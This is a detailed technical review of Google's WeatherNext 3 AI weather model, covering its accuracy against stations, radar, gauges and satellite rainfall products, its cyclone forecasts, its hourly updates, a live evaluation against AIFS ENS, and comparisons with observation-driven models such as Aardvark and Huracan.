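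Shah and colleagues also tested how well forecasts reproduce temperature differences between stations less than 3 km apart. The correlation with the measured differences was 0.56 for MOS and 0.24 for WeatherNext 3, whose station forecasts have a grid spacing of about 5 km. Most of MOS's advantage came from fixed differences between sites, which it copies from the station records. Without those fixed differences, the correlations were 0.22 for MOS and 0.21 for WeatherNext 3.

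WeatherNext 3 has a practical advantage that these scores don't measure. Its station head works anywhere with a known height, while MOS needs years of readings from a station before it can correct a forecast there. The developers acknowledge that statistical correction has a long history, but argue that building it into the model avoids a separate processing step and gives the correction access to the network's internal features. They note that other researchers are working on corrections for places without stations, though these require another model.

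### Rainfall against satellites, radar and gauges

For rain, Google compared the PARDIG head with WeatherNext 2 and ENS. At early lead times, the head's CRPS was up to 60% lower against IMERG, 30% lower against MRMS and 10% lower against rain gauges. The first two figures are for six-hour totals and the last is for 24-hour totals.

WeatherNext 3 trained on IMERG, so IMERG is not an independent reference here. The IMERG head learned to reproduce its quirks directly. The PARDIG head had a different target, but it shares most of the network with the IMERG head, so IMERG could have influenced it too. The IMERG and PARDIG products also depend on data from the same satellite mission. WeatherNext 2 learned rainfall only from the analyses, and ENS produces rain with ECMWF's physics model, so neither was fitted to IMERG.

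Coverage probably explains another part of the difference. IMERG includes the tropics, where rainfall forecasts from physics-based models are least reliable, and large areas where the older models produce drizzle that the satellites do not detect. A model that correctly forecasts no rain in these areas scores slightly better at millions of grid points. MRMS covers only the United States between 24° and 50°N, where the older models have less room for improvement. Training also used no radar data, so the 30% improvement against MRMS is stronger evidence of better forecasts than the 60% against IMERG.

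Gauges are also independent, but they measure rain at a single point. During a shower, one gauge may collect 10 mm while another a few kilometres away stays dry, and no single forecast for the grid cell can match both. If the average error were 3 mm and 2 mm of it came from this mismatch, a model that removed 30% of the remaining 1 mm would lower the total by only 10%, assuming the errors simply add up. Adding up rain over 24 hours also hides some timing errors, so predicting the right hour improves a model's score less.

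The ranking of the two rainfall heads depends on the reference dataset. The IMERG head has the lowest error against IMERG, but the PARDIG head does better against MRMS. Against 24-hour gauge totals, the two score about the same. If Google had tested only against IMERG, the older training target, IMERG itself, would have looked like the better choice.

Shalev and colleagues report that, measured against MRMS at a lead time of six hours, the CRPS of the PARDIG head was about 15% lower than that of the IMERG head and 30% lower than that of the head trained on analysis rainfall. The CRPS of the IMERG head was therefore about 18% lower than that of the analysis head. All three heads belong to the same model and start from the same data, so the older models' coarser grids cannot explain these differences. But all three also helped to train the shared network, so the analysis head may have benefited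 from the satellite products, and a model that had never trained on them might do worse.

### Calibration and heavy rain

Google also checked whether the forecast probabilities of rain were right on average. If 80% of the members predict more than 1 mm in six hours, that much should fall in about 80% of such cases. If it falls in only 60%, the ensemble is overconfident. WeatherNext 2 and ENS were both overconfident. ENS was especially overconfident six hours into the forecast, probably because its physics model needs time to settle after starting from the analysis. The PARDIG head of WeatherNext 3 was better calibrated throughout the 15 days. Google published this test only against IMERG. The results might differ against gauges or radar, particularly in regions where IMERG itself has too much or too little rain.

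The Brier scores use precipitation thresholds of 0.2, 1 and 4 mm in six hours. Both satellite-trained heads beat WeatherNext 2 and ENS at all three thresholds, whichever reference Google used. The improvement was largest near the boundary between rain and no rain, so much of the gain in overall CRPS may come from better distinguishing dry weather from light rain.

The highest threshold, 4 mm in six hours, averages less than 0.7 mm an hour, far below the amounts that cause floods. Google stopped there because heavier rain is rare and scores for it are less reliable. If an event happens 1% of the time, a forecast that always gives a 1% chance has a Brier score of 0.0099, and one that always rules the event out scores 0.0100. With such small differences, a few storms can change which of two models looks better. Reliable results would need more years of data or a score designed for extremes,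 and the developers leave this to future work.

Shalev and colleagues tested PARDIG itself at much higher rain rates. During the floods in Kerr County, Texas, in July 2025, PARDIG had a critical success index of 0.29 for rain of at least 15 mm an hour, compared with 0.08 for IMERG. This shows that WeatherNext 3 has a better target to learn heavy rain from. It doesn't show that the model can predict such a storm, because PARDIG was estimating rain that had already fallen.

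Flood forecasters also need the total rain over a whole river basin. An ensemble can have the right range of rain at every point and still get this total wrong. For example, two neighbouring towns might each have a 50% chance of 20 mm. If one storm will hit both towns or neither, there is a 50% chance of 40 mm in total. If rain in one town is independent of rain in the other across the ensemble's members, the forecast chance drops to 25%. To test for such errors, Google averaged the rain over areas of different sizes, or took the highest value in each area, and then calculated the CRPS, again with IMERG as the reference. WeatherNext 3's lead over ENS did not shrink systematically as the areas grew.

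### Tropical cyclones

For cyclones in every ocean basin, Google compared WeatherNext 3 only with WeatherNext 2, which performs almost exactly like WeatherNext Cyclones, the leading AI model of the 2025 season. Because a new forecast arrives about six hours late, Google used the forecast from the previous six-hour cycle and corrected it with the storm's latest reported position and strength, as forecasters do in practice.

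WeatherNext 3 had slightly but consistently smaller errors in the position of storms and in their highest sustained wind. The improvement was larger for the size of the area with winds above 34 knots (63 km/h), mainly between one and three days ahead. Google counted a storm only when both models predicted it and it appeared in the official records. This makes the comparison fair for position and strength, but it leaves out storms that either model missed or wrongly predicted.

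WeatherNext 3's uncertainty estimates for cyclones were worse than WeatherNext 2's in some respects. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the spread between members matches the typical error of their average. WeatherNext 3's forecasts of storm strength and size generally had too little spread, and less than WeatherNext 2's. If the average forecast is a wind of 180 km/h and storms typically differ from it by 30 km/h, an ensemble with a spread of only 20 km/h will underestimate the chance of 220 km/h. The developers suspect that the larger network overfitted the cyclone records, which contain relatively few storms. For storm position, the spread matched the error slightly less well than in WeatherNext 2 at early lead times and slightly better at later ones.

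### Patterns and jumps in individual forecasts

Maps of single ensemble members contain faint hexagonal patterns, which follow the mesh inside the network. Google had already found these patterns in WeatherNext 2. They appear to some degree in most variables but are clearest in the rainfall and station forecasts. They arise because training scores each point separately.

The patterns are stronger in the PARDIG head than in the IMERG head. The developers attribute this to the sharper rainfall in PARDIG, which improves its scores but also makes faults in a single member easier to see. Averaging all 64 members does not remove the patterns completely. They are less visible in the median, the value that half the members exceed.

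Scoring each hour separately also allows the station forecasts to jump every six hours. For example, one member's temperature can shift almost everywhere at once between hours 12 and 13. The jumps are weaker for rainfall and not noticeable in the hourly analysis output. They matter little for estimating the chance of frost at 6 a.m., which only requires counting the members below 0 °C. The chance of twelve hours of unbroken frost is harder to get right, because it depends on how each member develops across at least one jump. The published station scores are calculated separately for each hour, so they would not reveal such an error.

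During development, Google found another fault, in which values at a few grid points drifted further from reality with every forecast step. This happened because quantities with natural limits, such as cloud cover, went outside the range the network had learned from. Google now cuts these values off at their limits after each step, so cloud cover stays between 0 and 100% and rainfall cannot become negative.

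The station head is also unreliable in Antarctica, where even the median has visible jumps. The 2024 station scores are unlikely to reflect this, since they come from airports, mostly outside Antarctica. The analysis output, which doesn't depend on stations, is probably the safer choice for Antarctic temperatures.

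## Comparisons that isolate the effect of the observations

WeatherNext 3 had lower errors than WeatherNext 2 in 2024, but Google changed much besides the use of observations between the two models. Measuring what the observations contribute requires two sets of forecasts that differ only in their use of observations. Google has published two comparisons that come close to this. One changes how often forecasts start, and the other changes the rainfall data that the model learns to predict, but both keep the satellite images.

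### Hourly against six-hourly starts

For the first comparison, *WeatherNext 3* sets the model in normal hourly operation against the identical model started only at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC. Nominal lead time would hide the benefit of hourly starts, because it ignores how old a forecast already is when someone uses it. Google therefore scored both versions by operational lead time, which begins at the moment of use:

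nominal lead time = operational lead time + age of the newest available forecast

Google assumes a seven-hour delay, with six hours for the input data to arrive and up to one hour to run the model and distribute the result.

Suppose someone at 16 UTC wants to know whether it will rain at 18 UTC. With hourly starts, the newest available forecast is the 09 UTC run, which is seven hours old, so the nominal lead time is 2 + 7 = 9 hours. With six-hourly starts, the newest is the 06 UTC run, which is ten hours old, so the nominal lead time is 12 hours. Hourly starts therefore shorten the lead time by three hours in this case.

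This advantage depends on the time of day:

| Time of use (UTC) | Newest run with hourly starts | Newest run with six-hourly starts | Advantage of hourly starts | Newest image in the hourly run (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 06 | 06 | 0 hours | 11 |
| 14 | 07 | 06 | 1 hour | 12 |
| 15 | 08 | 06 | 2 hours | 13 |
| 16 | 09 | 06 | 3 hours | 14 |
| 17 | 10 | 06 | 4 hours | 15 |
| 18 | 11 | 06 | 5 hours | 16 |

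At 19 UTC the 12 UTC run becomes available to both versions, and the pattern repeats. The six values average 2.5 hours, while the paper gives an average of roughly 3 hours. Google may have rounded up, or may have left out the hour in which the two versions are identical, since the other five values average exactly 3. The average does not depend on the assumed delay. If every forecast took eight hours to arrive, the same pattern would occur an hour later.

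Google scored hourly rainfall from the PARDIG head against IMERG and found that starting forecasts every hour instead of every six hours gained 2 to 3 hours of lead time. The hourly version's forecast for six hours ahead was therefore about as good as the six-hourly version's forecast for three to four hours ahead. IMERG is not an independent reference for WeatherNext 3, but this matters less here than in a comparison with another model, because both versions use the same trained network.

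The gain matters most for forecasts of the next few hours. In the 16 UTC example, the nominal lead time falls by a quarter, from 12 to 9 hours. For a forecast 36 hours ahead, it falls from 46 to 43 hours, or about 7%. Beyond about 41 hours, users have only the six-hourly runs.

The paper reports this test only for rain, which changes faster than most other variables. For wind, temperature and pressure patterns several days ahead, the paper says that a six-hour difference in lead time changes CRPS by about 5%. At that rate, starting the forecast 2.5 hours later would lower the error by only about 2%.

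### What a fresher start adds

Both versions in this test receive satellite images. The 06 UTC run already includes the mosaics up to 11 UTC, so the test measures the benefit of fresher starts, not the benefit of having images at all. A model with no images might do worse than the six-hourly version, in which case the full benefit of the images for rain would exceed 2 to 3 hours.

The test still provides some indirect evidence about the satellite images. All the runs in the table use ECMWF's 06 UTC analysis, so the only newer observations in the 09 UTC run are the mosaics for 12, 13 and 14 UTC. If satellite images were useless for predicting rain, the hourly runs would have no new measurements that could improve their forecasts.

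The 09 UTC run could still benefit from the HRES forecast, because it takes its atmospheric state from three hours into that forecast. In the 06 UTC run, the network has to calculate those three hours itself and may do so less accurately.

A third version could separate the two effects. It would start every hour from HRES forecasts but receive no images newer than those in the six-hourly run. Any gain over the six-hourly version would come from HRES, and any further gain in the full hourly version would come from the newer images. Google has not reported such a test.

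WindBorne, which operates weather balloons and sells forecasts, has published a similar comparison for its own global AI model. According to *What's New in WeatherMesh-6* (2026), the model runs six times in every six-hour cycle, and each run includes another hour of observations. The company compared these runs with the average of ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, from January to March 2026. In three-day forecasts of wind 100 m above the ground, the first run's error was 7.4% lower than that of the AIFS ENS average, and the sixth run's was 11.4% lower.

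The sixth run's error was therefore about 4.3% below the first run's. At 5% for every six hours, a lead time five hours shorter would reduce the error by about 4%, so the gain is roughly what would be expected from a more recent start. But WindBorne's new observations include balloon and microwave measurements, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of geostationary images either.

### Earlier global models with hourly forecasts

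The Weather Company, an American forecasting business, has run an hourly global model since 2019, so Google DeepMind is incorrect when it describes *WeatherNext 3* on its product page as the "first global weather model that generates forecasts every hour of the day".

The Weather Company's Global High-Resolution Atmospheric Forecasting system (GRAF) solves the equations of physics on a mesh of 24 million cells, with spacing from 15 km to 3 km. In *The Weather Company’s Global High-Resolution Atmospheric Forecasting (GRAF) System*, Cipriani (2024) describes it as the first model of its kind to combine global coverage, hourly updates and a grid fine enough to represent thunderstorms directly. The company made nearly the same claim at the launch, in *Weather intelligence for the future*.

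GRAF's hourly forecasts were short-term. As of June 2024, the 72-hour version ran only four times a day, although the company was preparing to run it every hour. GRAF might therefore not have contradicted a narrower claim about hourly forecasts for two days ahead, at least as the system stood in 2024.

But a comparison with WindBorne's model would have contradicted it. WindBorne announced WeatherMesh-6 on 1 June 2026, three months before WeatherNext 3. WindBorne's *WeatherMesh-6* documentation lists a new global forecast every hour, a range of 15 days and 128 ensemble members. WeatherNext 3 has a finer grid, 0.1° for surface variables against 0.25°, and gives surface values every hour instead of every three hours, but only four of its 24 daily runs extend to 15 days. Google's *WeatherNext, our most advanced AI for weather* obscures this difference by describing "15-day global probabilistic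 forecasts initialized hourly".

Google is more careful elsewhere. In its announcement, it credits the live satellite images for the hourly forecasts but does not claim to be first. The technical paper contrasts starting forecasts every hour with the six-hourly schedule of most global models, and its references include WindBorne's announcement.

An hourly schedule alone is also weak evidence of how much new information each forecast contains. GRAF was already updating every hour when The Weather Company's *Global High-Resolution Atmospheric Forecasting System (GRAF®)* still listed satellite radiation measurements among the data the company planned to add. Google could likewise start WeatherNext 3 every hour from successive HRES forecasts without using any new observations. The value of an update depends on which measurements have arrived since the last one and how well the model uses them.

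### Changing the rainfall target

In Google's second comparison, which concerns what the model learns to predict, Shalev and colleagues checked the three rainfall heads of WeatherNext 3 against MRMS radar data.

Six hours into the forecast, the IMERG head's error is about 18% lower than the analysis head's, and the PARDIG head's is 30% lower. More than half of the 30% reduction comes from replacing the rain in the analysis with a satellite estimate, and the rest comes from using a better satellite estimate. The PARDIG head also did better than the IMERG head for other rain intensities and for totals over other periods.

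Google trained one network with all three heads attached, not three separate models. The PARDIG paper's summary could give the impression of separate models because it describes WeatherNext 3 as making better rain forecasts "when trained to predict PARDIG".

This design could make the effect of the target look smaller or larger than it is. The analysis head may have benefited from the shared training, but hourly analysis rainfall had only a fifteenth of PARDIG's weight, so training did much less to adapt the network's features to that head. A model trained on analysis rainfall alone, with a normal weight, would be a fairer baseline.

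A different research group, Pfreundschuh, Kummerow and colleagues (2026), did train separate models. In *Prithvi-Precip*, they adapted an existing AI weather model to forecast precipitation every six hours, up to 96 hours ahead. The original model had learned from MERRA-2, a NASA reanalysis with a grid spacing of roughly 50 km. They trained one version to predict MERRA-2's precipitation and another to predict IMERG, then checked the forecasts against MRMS radar data and rain gauges at 524 automatic stations in Brazil.

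The version trained on IMERG was substantially more accurate over the whole 96 hours. This supports Google's result with a cleaner design and a different model. The size of the gain may differ for WeatherNext 3, because MERRA-2 and HRES have different rainfall errors.

A better training target can also help when the model receives no satellite data as input. Agrawal and colleagues trained their image-free version of Global MetNet to predict satellite radar measurements of rain from HRES data alone. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of HRES, and it had some skill for rain above 25 mm an hour, which HRES could hardly predict. HRES also predicts rain of at least 0.2 mm an hour more than twice as often as it occurs, an error that a network can learn to correct from past cases.

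The model has to turn temperature, wind and humidity into an amount of rain at every lead time. If training on a better target makes this step more accurate, forecasts for the fourth day improve as well as those for the first. Newer observations improve the starting point, but growing errors gradually cancel out that improvement during the forecast.

### The missing test without satellite images

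Neither of Google's experiments shows how WeatherNext 3 would perform without satellite images. The September paper doesn't report results for a version without them, and the later PARDIG paper compares rainfall heads, not models with different inputs.

The overall 2024 scores don't isolate the effect of the observations either. The large gains in humidity forecasts suggest that the images may have helped, but WeatherNext 3 also has a finer grid and more training data than WeatherNext 2. Its main network is also probably about 2.4 times as large, judging by its layers and features.

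Experiments with other models give some idea of how large this contribution might be and how long it might last. The *Prithvi-Precip* study is the most relevant because it also added satellite measurements to a global model's input. These came from geostationary satellites and from microwave instruments in lower orbits.

During training, the researchers hid the reanalysis data in a random 20% of cases and the satellite data in another random 20%. The finished model could therefore run on reanalysis data alone, satellite data alone, or both. Pfreundschuh and colleagues found that adding satellite data to the reanalysis improved rain forecasts for up to about 40 hours. The improvement was largest at short lead times and in the tropics and subtropics.

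The satellite measurements came from the same period as the reanalysis data, so the gain probably came from information that the reanalysis had left out or represented badly. WeatherNext 3 also receives newer images, which could increase the benefit. But it lacks the direct microwave measurements, and the images may add less to ECMWF's analyses than they would to MERRA-2. The 40 hours are therefore only a rough guide to the benefit for WeatherNext 3.

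Agrawal and colleagues also tested Global MetNet without geostationary images. Its critical success index fell by about 0.03 to 0.05 for current rain and changed little at later lead times. The full model's index was about 0.18 higher than that of HRES in the first hour, for rain of at least 0.2 mm an hour. Much of that difference probably comes from training on satellite radar, because this training corrects the excess drizzle in HRES.

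This result suggests a smaller and briefer effect than the one in *Prithvi-Precip*. It doesn't rule out a longer effect in WeatherNext 3, because Global MetNet forecasts only rain, up to 12 hours ahead. A global model can also use images to correct humidity and wind, and those corrections could affect its forecasts for days ahead. In ECMWF's physics-based system, denser measurements from geostationary satellites improved forecasts of temperature, humidity and wind for up to five days.

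A test with satellite-derived winds also points to a longer effect. *HealDA* (2026) describes a system that uses a neural network to estimate the state of the atmosphere directly from observations. Its developers removed two kinds of processed data from the input, satellite winds and radio occultation data. Many of the winds come from tracking clouds in geostationary images. The radio occultation data give temperature and humidity, based on how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites.

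Removing these two kinds of data shortened the lead time by about 3 to 6 hours. For example, forecasts that started at 06 or 18 UTC reached a given error in the 500 hPa height 10 hours earlier than forecasts from ERA5, and removing the data widened that gap to 13 hours. The developers removed both kinds together, so the winds' share of the loss is unknown.

The *HealDA* experiment also shows that removing an input from a trained network can make the input seem more important than it is. Much of the lost skill returned after the developers trained the network further without that input. A network that has always received an input may depend on it, even if it could have learned to get similar information from other data.

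The simplest way to test how much satellite images help WeatherNext 3 would be to run the existing model on the weather of 2024 with every image channel set to its average value, as Google did for training years before 2016. But all the training with the 0.1° grid used later years, when images were available, so the network may do worse without them than a model that never had them.

Training a second network without images would be a fairer test. Both networks could be trained at 1° or 0.25° instead of the full resolution, because WeatherNext 3 also receives the images on its coarse grid and begins its training at 1°. Comparing networks of the same size, trained on the same years with and without images, could show how much the images improve forecasts of wind, humidity and temperature, but not how much they improve fine detail in rainfall.

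Forecasts that Google has already made could also help isolate the effect of the satellite images. The mosaic has no data near the poles, so any improvement from the images should appear first in the tropics and middle latitudes and reach the polar regions later. A larger network or a longer training record would be less likely to produce this pattern. The paper's comparison with WeatherNext 2 gives global averages, which do not show where the improvement begins.

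## Evaluation of live forecasts

Google tested WeatherNext 3 on 2024 weather with a version trained for that purpose. The forecasts in Google Search, Gemini and Maps come from a newer version, which has to work with whatever data ECMWF and the satellites deliver each day. In July and August 2026, Google compared this newer version with three other systems in daily use, including AIFS ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble.

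### What a live test adds

A live forecast is issued before the weather happens, so the model cannot have been trained on the outcome. Developers can also rule this out when testing on past weather by ending the training data before the test period, as Google did for 2024, but outsiders then have to trust that no later data was included.

Live tests also use the data that forecasters have when they make a forecast. Earlier benchmarks, as Li and colleagues point out, mostly relied on reanalyses, which can include observations that would have arrived too late for a real forecast. The characteristics of live data can also change. For example, ECMWF's upgrade of 12 May 2026 altered the analyses that all these models start from, seven weeks before Google's test began.

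Evidence of how well live forecasts perform is still scarce. Meteorological Technology International, a trade magazine, warns that machine learning models are entering daily use faster than developers are publishing evidence of the models' live performance.

Google's test is not fully live, and *WeatherNext 3* describes it as "quasi-real time". The training data run to 30 June and training takes about a week, so Google probably made the forecasts for the first days of July afterwards. Google also counted lead time from the nominal start of each forecast, so a model would not score worse if its forecasts reached users an hour later than another's.

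### Google's test from 1 July to 11 August 2026

Google scored the forecasts that started at 00 and 12 UTC, a total of 84 over six weeks. The other models were WeatherNext 2, the physics-based ENS and version 2 of AIFS ENS, which ECMWF introduced with the May upgrade.

| Forecast | Reference | Result for WeatherNext 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Variables above the surface | The analysis each model started from | CRPS about 10% lower than AIFS ENS in the first week |
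| Surface variables on a 0.1° grid | HRES-fc0 | Substantial lead over AIFS ENS, partly due to interpolation |
| Temperature and humidity | Held-out airport stations | Station head has substantially lower errors than AIFS ENS |
| Wind speed | Held-out airport stations | CRPS about 5% lower than the other models |
| Rain over 6 hours | MRMS radar | PARDIG head has the lowest error |
| Rain over 6 and 24 hours | Rain gauges | PARDIG and IMERG heads about equal, both well ahead of AIFS ENS |

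AIFS ENS is harder to beat than ENS. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the centre's AI system had errors 5 to 15% lower than its physics-based system for most variables, and gained up to a day of lead time for rain. AIFS ENS also predicted rain better than ENS and WeatherNext 2 in Google's test. It was about as accurate as WeatherNext 2 for temperature at stations and slightly less accurate for wind.

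Google's comparison with WeatherNext 2 implies that errors grow by 5% every six hours. If so, a 10% lower CRPS corresponds to about half a day of lead time, and a five-day WeatherNext 3 forecast would be about as good as a four-and-a-half-day AIFS ENS forecast.

The station scores are the most convincing part of the test because thermometer readings don't depend on either developer's choice of analysis. But as in 2024, Google did not compare the station head with statistically corrected forecasts.

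Google could not evaluate the rain forecasts against IMERG because the Final version does not yet cover these weeks. The live evaluation therefore lacks the dataset against which WeatherNext 3 showed its largest gains in 2024, and which was also used to train it. The remaining scores are noisy, especially against MRMS, because its coverage is limited. But the relative performance of the two rainfall heads was similar to 2024, which is more informative than the exact margins.

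WeatherNext 3 also used information from after its nominal start times. Its 00 UTC run includes satellite images up to 05 UTC, so its six-hour forecast, for 06 UTC, uses images taken an hour earlier. This advantage is fair because the images are available when Google runs the model.

### Season, grids and ECMWF's upgrade

Six weeks is a short test. A year has almost nine times as many days, so chance differences between two models would be about three times smaller in a full-year average. Consecutive forecasts also cover much of the same weather, so the 84 forecast starts provide far fewer than 84 independent trials. A 10% lead across many variables and the whole globe is unlikely to be due to chance, but the slightly worse wind forecasts from AIFS ENS could be, and the developers warn against reading much into small differences.

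The station scores mainly describe summer because most weather stations are in the northern hemisphere. They include few of the cold, still nights when valley temperatures are hardest to predict from a coarse grid. MRMS also measured mostly summer rain, which often falls from small storms. It measured hardly any snow, for which PARDIG is a weaker training target. The live results do not include tropical cyclones.

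For forecasts above the surface, Google checked WeatherNext 3 against HRES-fc0 and AIFS ENS against the starting state of ECMWF's unperturbed AIFS forecast. Both references come from the same ECMWF data but are interpolated differently. If they differed by 0.3 °C near a mountain range, a forecast that matched one perfectly would have an error of 0.3 °C against the other. Using a separate reference for each model avoids this mismatch, but the two scores no longer measure exactly the same thing. A smoother reference is easier to predict, so if interpolation has smoothed the AIFS data more, the choice slightly favours AIFS ENS.

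The setup of the surface comparison, by contrast, favors WeatherNext 3. AIFS ENS has a grid spacing of roughly 30 km. ECMWF converts its forecasts to a 0.25° grid for public release, and Google then interpolated them to 0.1° and checked them against HRES-fc0. WeatherNext 3 predicts directly on the 0.1° grid and learned from the same kind of data as the reference. After allowing for these differences, Google still found WeatherNext 3 ahead for most surface variables and lead times. ENS was also at a disadvantage because Google used the public 0.25° version instead of its full 0.1° resolution.

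ECMWF's upgrade makes the comparison with WeatherNext 2 harder to interpret. WeatherNext 3 had trained on more than five months of data from the new physics model, most of it experimental. AIFS ENS had trained on some of it, and WeatherNext 2 on none. WeatherNext 2 therefore started from analyses slightly different from those it was trained on, and Google checked its gridded forecasts against analyses of the new kind. Checking forecasts against station readings instead avoids the second problem, but the starting analyses are still different. The comparison is fair for someone choosing a forecast in August 2026, because WeatherNext 2 was running under those conditions, but it is a weaker guide to how much better the new design is.

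The paper also gives two dates for when WeatherNext 2's training data end. The date is the end of 2025 in the description of the models and the end of 2024 in the account of the live test. Google announced WeatherNext 2 in November 2025, so the later date can only be right if Google retrained the model after that. Both dates fall before the new ECMWF data begin, so the disadvantage exists in either case. If the training data end in 2024, the missing year of other data could add to it.

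### Brightband's leaderboard

On its research page, Google calls WeatherNext 3 "the most advanced and accurate global weather model to date", citing live evaluations from outside the company. These come from Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench*, a public leaderboard that ranks AI and physics-based models. Brightband updates the scores daily, using standard metrics and an open toolkit.

Google quotes no scores with this statement and doesn't say how far ahead WeatherNext 3 was. It also doesn't name the variables, lead times, reference data or test period, all of which can change a ranking, as the choice of reference did for the two rainfall heads in 2024. Scoring against HRES analyses would favour models trained on them, while scoring against stations would favour the station head. A leaderboard can only measure accuracy, so "most advanced" has to be Google's own judgement.

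Google announced WeatherNext 3 on 3 September 2026, and the live version's training data end on 30 June. By the announcement, a test of that version on weather outside its training data could therefore cover at most about nine weeks, all in the northern summer. Daily scoring will make the leaderboard more informative once it includes a winter.

Brightband is a San Francisco company that develops AI forecasts. According to a profile on NeuronFeed, it combines machine learning with raw observations from satellites, radar, balloons and surface stations, so its interests overlap with Google's. The profile lists Ryan Keisler as a member of the founding team. Keisler is also named in the acknowledgments of the WeatherNext 3 paper, without details of the help given. Brightband's scores are "independent" in the sense that another company calculates them, which doesn't rule out contact between the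 two groups. The acknowledgment is not evidence that the scores are biased.

The similar name is not evidence of a formal link either. Google Research and ECMWF developed WeatherBench 2, an older benchmark for AI weather models, and other groups have adapted the name. For example, ExtremeWeatherBench is a community collection of extreme weather cases with data and scoring code. Its developers described it as motivated by WeatherBench "but not affiliated" with it in a 2025 National Academies slide deck, *Verification of AI models in Operational Centers*.

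In June 2026, WindBorne called its WeatherMesh-6 the most skilful global model, based on tests that ended in March. Google's live test did not include WeatherMesh-6. The two companies used different test periods and competitors, so their results do not establish whether WeatherNext 3 or WeatherMesh-6 is better.

### Other outside evidence

The not-for-profit research lab dynamical.org runs another public scorecard. The lab's homepage, *Cloud-optimized weather & climate data*, did not mention WeatherNext on 8 October 2026, but the scoring method would suit a test of the station head. According to *How Metrics Are Computed*, the lab compares forecasts with surface observations over the previous 90 or 180 days. It publishes temperature scores with and without a correction for each model's average error at each station. If a model has been 1.5 °C too warm at a station on average, the lab subtracts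 1.5 °C from all of that model's forecasts there.

The lab argues that this correction cannot systematically help one type of model more than another. That seems doubtful for WeatherNext 3, whose station head has already learned to remove many of these constant errors. The correction would now remove them from a model trained only on analyses too, so WeatherNext 3's lead would probably shrink. The size of that change would show how much of the station head's advantage could come from correcting each station's average error, which Google's tests do not establish.

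Anyone who tests WeatherNext 3 on past forecasts needs to check whether the dates fall within the model's training period. Google's data catalogue includes an experimental archive of forecasts starting on 1 January 2026, available to users who request access. If the live version produced all of it, the forecasts for January to June cover weather from the training period. Those months made up about three quarters of the archive at the time of the announcement. The comparison with corrected HRRR forecasts by Shah and colleagues ran from January to September 2026, so it may have the same problem. WeatherNext 3's lead over EMOS could then be partly due to the model having trained on the same weather.

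The US National Hurricane Center evaluated WeatherNext Cyclones, a close relative of WeatherNext 3, in its verification report for the 2025 season. The WeatherNext 3 paper cites this report as evidence that WeatherNext Cyclones set a new standard in live storm forecasting. The report is stronger evidence than a developer's six-week test because it comes from a weather service and covers a whole season, but it applies to the older model.

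Google describes WeatherNext as an experimental system and tells people to rely on official warnings to protect life and property. That advice fits the evidence, since Google has left evaluating its forecasts of extreme rain to future work. Running the model on a fixed set of disasters, such as the cases in ExtremeWeatherBench, would test it on the weather for which people most need warnings.

### Testing the hourly updates and satellite images

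Google's live test covers only two starting times a day, so it provides no evidence about the hourly updates. The scorecard from dynamical.org would not show their benefit either, because it groups forecasts by whole days of lead time and averages over all starting times. A nine-hour forecast from 06 UTC and another from 09 UTC would count equally, although a user at 16 UTC would benefit from the newer one.

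An outside group with access to the archive could measure the benefit of hourly starts. For every hour of the day, it would compare the newest forecast available to users with the newest one from the 00, 06, 12 or 18 UTC runs. It would check both against airport stations and rain gauges rather than IMERG, which Google used in its own experiment on hourly starts. The test would cover only the first two days, because the runs between the main ones end after 48 hours. Those runs also offer a different range of variables, according to Google's user guide.

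Outsiders can't measure the effect of the satellite images from the archive alone, because every forecast in it uses them. They would need access to WeatherNext 3 itself to run it without the images. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced that the company was making WeatherNext Cyclones open source, which lets outsiders experiment with that model's inputs, but those inputs don't include satellite images.

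## Experiments with models that start from observations alone

WeatherNext 3 adds satellite images to ECMWF's analysis. Several other AI models do without that analysis and work out the current state of the atmosphere from observations alone. Some of them already have lower errors than physics-based forecasts for conditions near the ground over the next few days. Most are still less accurate than physics-based forecasts at predicting the large-scale weather patterns that matter later in the week.

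A model without an analysis must still combine scattered measurements of different kinds into some description of the atmosphere, as data assimilation does, even if nobody publishes that description as a map (Rivera, 2026, *Predecir el tiempo directamente desde las observaciones*). Developers have tried two designs. In an observation-to-analysis system, a neural network turns measurements into a complete grid of temperature, wind, humidity and pressure, and a forecast model starts from that grid. In direct observation prediction, a network learns to predict future measurements from past ones. This network describes the atmosphere in internal numbers that need not correspond to temperature or wind.

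### Aardvark Weather and Huracan

*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Aardvark Weather, a system with three parts. An encoder turns observations into a global grid with 1.5° spacing, about 170 km at the equator. A processor predicts the weather 24 hours later and repeats this step for up to ten days. A decoder produces temperature and wind forecasts for individual weather stations.

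Aardvark uses measurements from weather stations, ships and balloons. Its satellite inputs are microwave and infrared soundings, geostationary images and radar measurements of wind over the sea. All these inputs amount to about 8% of the observations available to physics-based systems. Most of the useful information comes from the satellites, and the starting state became much less accurate when the team retrained the encoder without satellite data.

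The team tested Aardvark on 2018 weather, using ERA5 as the reference. Aardvark matched or beat GFS, the main American physics-based global model, for most variables and lead times, but not for the height of the 500 hPa pressure level. It came close to HRES for most variables, but its errors were larger high in the atmosphere and in the first days of the forecast. Its scores at longer lead times look better partly because its forecasts become blurred, which lowers the average error.

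Microsoft's *Huracan* (Ni, Weyn and colleagues, 2025) produces an ensemble instead of a single forecast. It uses microwave and infrared sounders, geostationary images, radio occultation data, balloons and land stations on a 1° grid. Huracan keeps the cycle of ordinary data assimilation, but its network corrects the previous forecast with new observations in a single step. The team ran 48 of these cycles in parallel, starting them all from ERA5 on 1 October 2023 and continuing through 2024 with no further physics-based data.

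Ni and colleagues compared 100 Huracan forecasts from 2024, running up to ten days ahead, with ENS. Huracan's CRPS was lower than that of ENS, or within 2% of it, for 559 of 697 combinations of variable and lead time (80.2%). Huracan did well on temperature and humidity but was slightly behind on pressure and 500 hPa height. The team also created a stronger baseline by starting an AI forecast model from ECMWF's ensemble of analyses. Huracan matched or beat this baseline in 65.1% of combinations.

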